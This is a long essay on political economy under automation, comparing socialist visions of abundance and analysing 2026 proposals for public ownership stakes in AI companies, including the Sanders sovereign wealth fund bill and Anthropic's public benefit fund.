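| Cultured beef burgers on sale in 2020 for about $50, and cheaper than ordinary barbecue meat within a decade | Wrong about 2020, when only cultured chicken went on sale, in Singapore. Unlikely by 2030 |
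| A NASA spacecraft at 16 Psyche by 2026 | Late. It left in October 2023 and should arrive in 2029 |
| Machines that do more and more mental work | Right |

The 2040 date was more a target than a forecast. Levy objected in 2019 that Britain generated far more electricity from gas than from wind, but by 2024 the two were about equal, so Bastani was right about the trend. Levy's larger objection still stands: only about a quarter of the fuel Britain used went into generating electricity, and steelmaking, heating and transport are harder to decarbonize.

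Producing cultivated meat affordably in large volumes was still an unsolved problem in 2024, according to McGraw Center's *The Revolution That Died on Its Way to Dinner*. Asteroid mining is further away. In 2023, a NASA mission that had cost more than $1 billion brought back 122 grams of rock and dust.

Bastani wrongly assumed that a product becomes cheap once its design does. Costs have fallen fastest for software and for mass-produced goods such as solar panels. The recipe for a cultured steak may be information, but growing the steak still takes steel tanks, sterile conditions and food for the cells.

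### Full automation as a political demand

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams had already put automation at the centre of socialist strategy in *Inventing the Future* (2015). They demand full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and an end to the belief that people must work to deserve a living. They treat full automation as a goal to approach, since some jobs may be too hard to automate and people may prefer to keep others. *How to Use Left Populism to Win a Post-Work Economy*, a summary of their strategy, explains that wage labour would continue and most people would choose to earn something on top of the basic income.

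Bastani prefers free services to cash. Srnicek and Williams want a basic income, but as a supplement to the welfare state, so the two positions are closer than their slogans. They disagree more about local politics. Srnicek and Williams think the left has wasted its energy on small local projects, while Bastani wants to build on them. Dale calls Bastani's book "entertaining but absurd", but thinks Bastani argues well for local ownership and free services.

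The demands for a basic income and for full automation support each other at first, but automation then weakens workers' power to defend the basic income. If cleaners can afford to refuse bad jobs, employers have to pay them more or buy machines, as van der Veen and Van Parijs had argued. Once machines do the cleaning, employers no longer need the cleaners, who then can't put pressure on them by refusing to work.

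### Slow growth and plenty without full automation

The historian Aaron Benanav argued in two 2019 essays and a 2020 book, *Automation and the Future of Work*, that Bastani, Srnicek and Williams have misunderstood why good jobs are scarce. As the 1966 commission had pointed out, jobs can disappear because output grows too slowly as well as because machines improve quickly. For example, jobs could start to disappear even when technology advances half as fast as before, if output grows more slowly still.

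| | Growth in output | Growth in output per worker | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 5% | 4% | +1% |
| Stagnation | 1% | 2% | −1% |

Benanav thinks this is what happened to manufacturing. Horgan (2021) traces his explanation to the historian Robert Brenner, who dates a "long downturn" from the growth of manufacturing after the Second World War. As more countries built factories to supply the same markets, the world had too much capacity, profits fell and firms invested less. Services did not grow fast enough to make up for it. Most people cannot afford to stay unemployed, so they take part-time or insecure work. Benanav therefore expects rising under-employment rather than mass unemployment.

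Productivity figures support him. If machines had been replacing people unusually fast, output per hour should have risen unusually fast too. But American productivity has had only one short burst of growth since the early 1970s, around the turn of the century, according to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). Storm cites a 2026 survey in which about 80 per cent of 6,000 firms using generative AI in four countries reported no measurable effect on jobs or productivity. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, says some firms blame AI for layoffs they made for other reasons, such as freeing up cash.

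Some of the evidence counts against Benanav's account. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation displaced American workers faster after 1987 than before, and the account cannot easily explain why call centres shrank while other office work grew. A critic in Sublation Magazine objects that Benanav gives no structural reason why capitalism could not escape stagnation. His argument is strong as a history of the past fifty years but much weaker as a forecast, because AI that could do most jobs would both raise output and remove the need for workers.

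Benanav's other argument does not depend on his economics. He thinks abundance is a social relationship in which nobody's livelihood is ever at stake in their dealings with other people. He points out that Thomas More, Cabet, Marx and the anarchist Peter Kropotkin all thought a society could achieve this without automating production, by sharing out the necessary work and leaving people free the rest of the time. Suppose a town needs 4,000 hours of farming, cooking, cleaning and care a week. If 100 of its 400 adults do all of it, they work 40 hours each, but if all 400 share it, they work ten. A machine that then halved the work would save each person another five hours, compared with the 30 that sharing saved each of the original 100 workers.

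Some work, such as surgery, takes years to learn, so a town could not share all of its work this way. Benanav's proposal also requires the town to produce enough for everyone, but many countries are already rich enough for that. Levy makes a similar point about the past, arguing that social structures and trade policies turned a failed potato harvest into a catastrophe during the Irish famine of the 1840s. If people starved for political reasons when there was food, better technology alone would not have saved them.

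### Machines as a means of control

Bastani treats technology as something capitalism develops and socialists can then take over. *Marx on AI* (Dillow, 2026) argues that owners shape technology from the start, partly to weaken workers. One of Dillow's sources, the political theorist Langdon Winner, described how a Chicago factory that made reaping machines installed moulding machines in the 1880s. They made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled people could operate them. The owner broke the skilled moulders' union and then stopped using the machines.

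An owner can gain from an inferior machine if it keeps wages down. Suppose workers cost 100 a day and a machine that does the same job costs 110. If a union could push wages up to 120, the machine would save the owner 10, though it wastes resources compared with employing workers at the old wage. Dillow also cites research on cameras and barcode scanners that let firms watch low-paid workers more closely. A society that took over such machines would inherit tools for supervising people as well as for producing goods. Competition partly limits the use of such machines, because a rival who pays decent wages and uses better machines may be able to charge less.

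Socialists in 2026 disagree about whether to fight AI or take it over. In *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, Hart-Landsberg (2026) argues that talk of coming abundance hides an agenda that includes more fossil fuels, corporate tax cuts and weaker programmes against inequality. Zhao Levi, who wrote an *Anti-AI Manifesto*, condemns the industry but hopes machines will one day free everyone from necessary toil. In *AI Socialism*, Chapman (2026) reports that Levi now wants the Democratic Socialists of America, the largest socialist organisation in the United States, to set up a working group on AI.

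Levi has also suggested that a single AI "caretaker" might do most necessary work. Chapman asks who could challenge its decisions or leave it, and notes that public ownership alone does not answer this. He would give elected councils of data-centre technicians, content moderators and electricity workers access to budgets and safety reports, with seats for patients, tenants and others the systems affect. This is a sensible safeguard as long as those workers are necessary, but a council of technicians has less power over a data centre that maintains itself.

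*Anarchist Automation* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) would apply the needs principle good by good. Software, knowledge and other things that cost almost nothing to copy would be free to everyone. Food, energy and manufactured goods would still have prices based on their cost, but everyone would receive a guaranteed minimum, whether or not they could contribute. People would always have at least two providers to choose from, so no single organisation could control the supply of any of these goods. This plan requires less abundance than Bastani's and could begin sooner, but someone would still have to pay for the guaranteed minimum.

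### When owners no longer need workers

The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla also sees politics as the obstacle. When Musk predicted that money would not matter by 2036, Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

In the past, workers could influence politics partly because they could stop production. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers struck for three days and won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, and their next contract limited automation. Cranes had already replaced most dock labour, but ships still could not unload without the remaining workers. Partial automation can therefore give a small group of workers more power, just as it can raise their wages. If the cranes needed nobody, a strike would cost the port's owners nothing, so the power to strike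 may be greatest shortly before full automation removes it.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this argument to governments in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). States have had a selfish reason to provide schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. A government that spends £100,000 on educating a child who later pays £300,000 in tax gets back more than it spent. If AI does all the work and supplies the revenue, the government gets no such return. Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", in which rulers whose revenue comes from oil have little reason to invest in their people or listen to them.

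*Four Futures*, an essay by Peter Frase, describes a still darker possibility, in which resources stay scarce and the rich come to see everyone else as a danger to get rid of. That requires far more than indifference from the rich, but rulers whose police and soldiers were machines would have less to fear from a hungry population.

Oil states offer mixed evidence. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found that greater reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway, which already had free elections and strong courts when companies found oil there in 1969, taxes their oil profits at 78 per cent. Rulers who don't face elections sometimes share oil wealth too. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia promised its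 citizens about $130 billion in housing, jobs and other benefits. But the Gulf monarchies share far less with migrant workers, who make up most of the population in several of them.

Votes can also protect people who do not work. British pensioners cannot strike, yet since 2011 governments have raised the state pension almost every year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5 per cent. Data centre owners need courts to enforce their contracts and police to protect their buildings, so a government that controls both can tax them or buy them out.

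The comparison with pensioners offers limited reassurance. Workers support generous pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, but the owners of AI would not expect to become poor. Owners could also spend their wealth on winning elections or weakening the courts. Drago and Laine's curse is therefore a real danger, though Norway suggests that strong institutions can prevent it if they are in place before the money arrives. Workers therefore have reason to seek public ownership or legal rights to income while employers still need them. Bastani's hope that technology will lead the way tends to obscure this.

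### What people could still contribute

Even if the sharing worked, full automation would raise a new problem for the first half of Marx's slogan. "From each according to his ability" assumes that other people need what someone is able to do. Anna could still bake bread, but Bruno would not need her to.

Some socialists would not mind. Marx's son-in-law Paul Lafargue wanted machines to cut the working day to three hours, half a century before Keynes suggested the same. Dissident Voice's *The Relevance of Utopianism* recommends Lafargue's *The Right to Be Lazy* to Benanav's readers. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the Irish philosopher John Danaher goes further than Lafargue. He welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks it is bad for most people, partly because it dominates their lives and thoughts. But he worries that machines will also take over science and other efforts to improve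 the world, leaving people with nothing important to achieve. His preferred answer is a life built around games, in the wide sense of the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles, as golfers do when they use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole.

Games could satisfy people's wish to use their abilities. They would do less to realise Marx's hope that work would become "life's prime want", if Kandiyali is right that people in Marx's communism find fulfilment by meeting one another's needs. A chess player develops her abilities without meeting anyone's needs, except perhaps her opponent's wish for a good match.

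In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how far the loss of purpose could go. Someone who gives up work might exercise or spend more time raising her children, but a drug could make her just as fit and a robot might be a better parent. Bostrom thinks pleasure, beauty and activities that people enjoy for themselves could still make such a life good. He also notes that some purposes depend on a particular person. If a dying friend asks Anna to finish a letter, a machine can't fulfil that request for her, even if it writes better prose.

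A society could reserve some work for people, but this can conflict with the principle of distribution by need. Suppose human surgeons harm 30 patients in every 1,000 and robots harm 10. Keeping the human surgeons in work would give them a purpose, but 20 more patients in every 1,000 would be harmed, and patients need the safer operation. This conflict doesn't arise in teaching a child or sitting with someone who is ill if the child or patient prefers a human, because a person then meets a need that a robot cannot.

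People could also keep governing, including deciding whose needs come first and whether the system treats people fairly. An AI might do this well too, but citizens who left this to the machines would have no way to defend their share if the machines, or whoever controlled them, stopped providing it.

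## Public stakes in AI companies: the proposals of 2026

People could gain a lasting claim on what machines produce by owning part of the companies that build them. In 2026 a socialist senator, a Republican president and the two best-known AI companies each proposed a version of this idea. The largest plan would give the public half of the industry and half of the votes, while the smallest leaves the shares, for now, with the company that issued them.

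### Earlier plans for spreading ownership

The American economist John Roemer proposed a scheme in *A Future for Socialism* (1994) that would give every citizen an equal number of coupons on reaching adulthood, to be used to buy shares, mostly through mutual funds. Shareholders would receive cash dividends but could not sell their shares for cash, and the shares would return to the state when the holder died. People could still swap one share for another, so coupon prices would show which firms were doing badly. Russia did allow cash sales of the privatisation vouchers it gave its citizens in 1992, and many people sold theirs for very little.

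Roemer also thought that thinly spread ownership would change what companies lobby for. Suppose a factory can make an extra $100 million by polluting a river. Ten equal owners would each gain $10 million, which gives them good reason to fight a clean-water law. If 100 million people owned the factory equally, each would gain $1 and have to live with the polluted river.

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, but their ownership would not change. In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion,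 a company that earns $2 trillion in a year owes about $171 billion, and one that earns $100 billion owes nothing. The promise costs little while nobody knows which company will win, just as the founders of the kibbutz could agree to share because they didn't know which of them would prosper.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, preferred a tax. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he suggested that large companies pay 2.5 per cent of their market value every year in shares, and that landowners pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in cash. A fund would distribute the shares and cash among all American adults, and he thought each might get about $13,500 a year within a decade. After ten years, the public would have received about 22 per cent of each company.

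### How the Sanders bill would work

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. Its opening findings describe AI as a public resource because companies trained it on books, songs, code and conversations that people produced over generations.

A company would pay the tax by issuing new shares until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million and give them to a public fund. No money would leave the company, so even one with heavy losses could pay. An investor's stake would be halved, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, for instance.

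The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, advanced robots, or models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. A company such as Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest, and would owe the tax only on the AI part. Smaller companies would owe nothing until they passed the threshold, and then the full tax of half the company.

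A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and place as many directors on each company's board as those shares allow. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by the leaders of the Senate and the House, with no more than four from one party. The commission and its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and the directors could do so even when that goes against the company's financial interests.

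With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority but could not pass one if every other shareholder opposed it. Other shareholders rarely all vote the same way, so the commission would often get what it wanted. The fund would also receive half of every class of share, apparently including the special shares that elect most of Anthropic's board.

Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but one clause in his proposal may make that difficult. It bars the commission from voting its shares in a way that coordinates how rival companies compete. If the commission voted to delay new models at OpenAI and Anthropic in the same month, the companies could argue that it had broken this rule. If it delayed only one company's models, the other would gain customers.

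### From $7 trillion to $1,000 a person

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. The arithmetic is right, since five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,023 for each of about 342 million people, before the fund's running costs. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) overstates the payment twelvefold.

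In 2025 the federal poverty line was $15,650 for a person living alone and $32,150 for a family of four. The payment would cover 6.5 per cent of the line for a person living alone, and four payments would cover about 13 per cent of the line for a family of four. To pay everyone enough to reach the line without any other income, the fund would have to be about 8 times as large if everyone lived in families of four, and about 15 times as large if everyone lived alone.

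If a fund that owns half of each company is worth $7 trillion, the companies must be worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic could account for only a small part of that, since investors valued them at roughly $850 billion and $1 trillion in the first half of 2026. Most of the fund would have to be shares in chipmakers, data-centre owners and the AI businesses of the big technology companies.

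A large fund does not guarantee a large payment either. Sanders's summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts Alaska's fund at over $89 billion, or around $120,000 per resident. That is nearly six times what Sanders's fund would hold per American. Yet Alaska's 2025 dividend was only $1,000, because the state spends most of the money it draws from the fund on public services. Under Sanders's bill, Congress would also decide how much goes to direct payments. The bill authorises spending 5 per cent of the fund's value each year on those payments, health care, education, housing and the environment, but Congress would have to approve the money first.

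### Where the cash would come from

Companies could pay the tax in shares, but the fund would need cash to make payments to people. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects this money to come from the companies' dividends, and that he acknowledged many AI firms make no profit. It also reports that the fund could not sell its shares. The bill itself rules out only payouts that would require a sale, but the effect on the annual payment is the same.

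Every share of the same class gets the same dividend, so for the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in all. That is more than the roughly $630 billion that all the companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms paid in 2024. Technology companies usually pay out much less than 5 per cent of their value.

| Dividend as a share of company value | Cash the fund receives | Per person |
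|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $35 billion | $102 |
| 1% | $70 billion | $205 |
| 2% | $140 billion | $409 |
| 5% | $350 billion | $1,023 |

The commission's directors could press for higher dividends, but a company without profits would have to borrow to pay them or spend less on research and data centres. Congress could instead pay the $1,000 out of ordinary taxes until the shares produce income, though the money would not yet come from AI.

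Sanders's office adds that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The bill forbids bailouts, so the Treasury would not have to put money in, but the public would own half the shares and so bear half the loss. If the companies lost half their value, a 5 per cent payout would fall to about $510 a person.

The bill has not advanced since its introduction. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists it as S.4825, with Sanders as the only sponsor and referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June as the last action. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

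### What OpenAI, Amodei and Trump have suggested

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no shares. In July, the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values that stake at $42.6 billion and reports that Altman wants every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund.

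If OpenAI alone took part and the fund paid out 5 per cent annually, each American would get about $6 a year. If all the companies counted in Sanders's $14 trillion figure took part, each American would get about $100 a year. A 5 per cent stake is only about two years' worth of the tax Altman proposed in 2021.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. One possibility was to put shares into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, but adults would get nothing unless Congress changed the rules. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* notes that the plan would probably need approval from Congress and would fall well short of giving the government control.

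Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a June essay quoted by Roll Call that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. He discussed paying for a basic income through taxes on the companies concerned or a higher tax on capital gains. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, in which each person would own investments.

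A founder whose shares rise from $1 billion to $100 billion owes no capital gains tax until he sells, and he can live on loans in the meantime. A tax paid in shares, like Sanders's, reaches the gain at once. Capital accounts raise Roemer's old question of whether people could sell what was in them. A bill would have to settle this, but Amodei's suggestions have not become one.

President Donald Trump also likes the idea of a public stake. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), he told reporters in June that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and would make people rich. The same article puts the stakes under discussion at 1 to 5 per cent. The Free Press Journal reports that his administration already owns shares in Intel, IBM and several mining and quantum computing firms. Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but no formal fund existed by June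 2026, according to Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* also quotes DeHaven's view that an executive order cannot create one.

### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic is the only one of these companies that has set shares aside. On 18 October 2026, *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that 5 per cent of the company's shares would go to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares this announcement with the stock market listing documents Anthropic filed eight days later. The documents state that Anthropic had already contributed 846,840,960 shares, and they don't mention a vote.

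The shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports an offer price of $83. The fund's holding was worth about $70 billion at that price and about $94 billion at the opening price of $111.50. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that investors bought despite fears of an AI bubble.

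The board may add up to 2 per cent more each time the share price rises by half, starting from the offer price. The first step is at $124.50, and the price has to be above that on at least 90 of 120 trading days, so the board cannot add anything before about April 2027. At 2 per cent a step, a fund that began with 5 per cent would need 23 steps to reach Sanders's 50 per cent, by which time the share price would have risen about 11,000-fold.

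The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, and the board decides who gets the money until it approves a structure for the fund. The fund's shares carry no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the directors, while the co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. So far Anthropic has only moved shares to its own subsidiary, and the public gains nothing until the board gives some away or sells some and donates the proceeds.

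Critics have complained that the commitment settles little. ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) quotes Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, who welcomed it but found it "all so abstract". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control. Anthropic has promised more detail in the coming months. It also counts about 20 per cent of its shares as dedicated to the public good, but most of that consists of pledged donations from its founders and staff and matching gifts from the company.

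| | Who owns the shares | Who controls the companies | Who gets the money | Does need affect payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | A federal fund (50%) | A public commission has half the votes | People in the United States | Not for equal cash; possibly for services |
| OpenAI's proposal | A public fund (5%) | Existing owners and boards | Every citizen | No |
| Amodei's taxes | Existing owners | Existing owners and boards | Everyone, or people who lose work | Only with targeted support |
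| Amodei's capital accounts | Each account holder | Mostly existing owners and boards | Account holders | No |
| Trump's partnership | The public (1–5% discussed) | Not settled | "The American public" | Not so far |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic (5%) | Anthropic's board, trust and founders | Whoever the board chooses | Only if the board decides so |

None of these plans requires payments according to need. Sanders's bill comes closest, because its list of purposes includes health care and housing, which a government can provide according to need, as the NHS does with health care. An equal payment of $1,023 a year would cover less than one month of the care Dina needed in the earlier example.

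### The regulator as shareholder

DeHaven objects that the government cannot be neutral towards companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them and can take them to court. The Financial Times reported OpenAI's talks only days after Washington delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model, and Axios points out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in such decisions. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5 per cent stake would lose about $4 billion and a 50 per cent stake about $43 billion.

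A public stake would add to a conflict of interest the government already has. It takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax, so it loses money when it restrains a profitable company. Yet governments ban cigarette advertisements even though they tax cigarettes heavily. Roemer's example of the river suggests that broad public ownership could even help, because citizens who would gain $100 a year from a dangerous product would also bear the risk. But officials who needed the money for next year's budget might be less willing to restrict the product.

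Sanders's commission creates another danger because it would give a few political appointees half of the votes in the most powerful companies in the country. The president could dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two federal boards with similar protection while their lawsuits continued. If one party controlled both houses of Congress, its leaders would write all the lists of candidates. A president who controlled the commission could steer the companies' hiring or their chatbots' answers about an election. OpenAI's plan carries less of this risk, but it lacks half of what Sanders wants, a way for the public to stop a company from doing something harmful.

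### Investment and risk, compared with Norway

The Center Square quotes analysts who expect the Sanders tax to put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill addresses part of this concern by treating a company that moves overseas as American if its old shareholders still own most of it, or if its managers stay in the United States and it keeps significant business there. But founders could still start new companies in London or Singapore.

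A bigger problem for investment is that the supposedly one-time tax would recur. Whenever a company issued more shares, to raise money or pay its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number free. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, the fund owns half of it, and it can spend $20 billion on a data centre that will be worth $30 billion.

| How the company pays | Company's value afterwards | Fund's gain | Private owners' gain |
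|---|---|---|---|
| From its own cash | $210 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| By selling new shares | $230 billion | $15 billion | −$5 billion |

In the second row, private investors put up all $20 billion, but the fund gets half of the data centre. They would lose money on a project that makes the country richer, so they would refuse unless they expected the data centre to be worth more than twice its cost. Established companies could use their profits or borrow instead. Young companies that depend on selling shares would suffer most.

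Norway's 78 per cent tax on oil profits takes a larger share but does less damage to investment, because the state also shares the costs. Companies can deduct most of what they invest straight away, so the state in effect pays about 78 per cent of the cost. On a project that costs $20 billion and returns $30 billion, the company pays about $4.4 billion and gets back $6.6 billion. Congress could do something similar by having the fund pay for its half of any new shares, though the fund would then need cash before it had received any dividends.

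The Norwegian government puts its oil revenue into a fund worth about $2 trillion. The fund invests only abroad, owns small stakes in thousands of companies and may hold no more than 10 per cent of any one of them. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund's value each year, which pays for roughly a quarter of the national budget, including hospitals and pensions. Citizens receive no dividend cheques. Norway has turned a risky income from one industry into a steadier one from the world economy, and it distributes much of the proceeds through services that people use when they need them.

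Sanders cites Norway as a model, but his fund would hold half of every large company in a single industry. DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska saved money from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas this fund would take shares from private owners. Sanders replies that the public helped make AI by writing what the models learned from. That is a fair argument for some payment, but it doesn't explain why the public's share should be 50 per cent when engineers, chipmakers and investors contributed too.

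Concentrating the fund in AI companies gives workers who fear automation a kind of insurance. If AI replaces most workers, these companies will probably be worth far more, so the fund will grow just when people lose their wages. The shares will fall if AI falls short of expectations, but most people will still have jobs. The more serious conflict is between diversification and control, because a fund cannot keep half of the votes in AI companies while selling their shares to buy other assets.

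### People in countries that own little AI

The findings in Sanders's bill include the principle that wealth from AI "must benefit humanity", but the bill would pay only people in the United States, about 4 per cent of humanity. Writers in Lagos and programmers in Warsaw also produced text and code that the models learned from. So if training data gives the public a claim on AI companies, people in other countries have that claim too.

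Shared equally among 8.3 billion people, the fund's $350 billion a year would come to about $42 each. Under the needs principle, much of it would go to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. If they received all of it, each would get almost $440 a year, or about $1.20 a day, which would buy more than it does in America because prices in poor countries are lower. That would greatly improve their lives, whereas the same fund would lift an American only 6.5 per cent of the way to the national poverty line.

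A national fund can also pay the wrong people. If a call centre in Manila replaces its staff with an American chatbot, the workers lose their wages and the chatbot's owners gain. Under Sanders's bill, half of that gain would go to the American public, including billionaires such as Elon Musk, and none to the workers in Manila.

There is a practical case for starting with a national fund. Congress can tax American companies and answers to American voters, who might support a fund that paid them but reject one that sent most of its money abroad. No world government exists to run a global fund. But a national fund would also give American voters a financial reason to resist foreign taxes on American AI companies, since those taxes would reduce their payments.

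Voluntary schemes can cross borders more easily. O'Keefe and colleagues meant the Windfall Clause to benefit humanity as a whole. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Associated Press in May that she expected the company's success to help "everyone around the world" share in the prosperity it hopes AI will create. The company's fund could make payments to "specific populations" anywhere, but Anthropic has not named any. Divided among everyone in the world, $70 billion would provide a single payment of only about $8 each.

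Countries without AI companies can tax what foreign AI companies sell to their citizens, as in Wossnig's simulation. They can also buy shares, as Norway does, and Anthropic's listing has made that easier. The obstacle is how much money they would need. If a country of 20 million people with an average income of $2,000 a year followed Norway's rule of spending 3 per cent of its fund annually, paying everyone $100 a year would require a fund of about $67 billion, or 20 months of national income.
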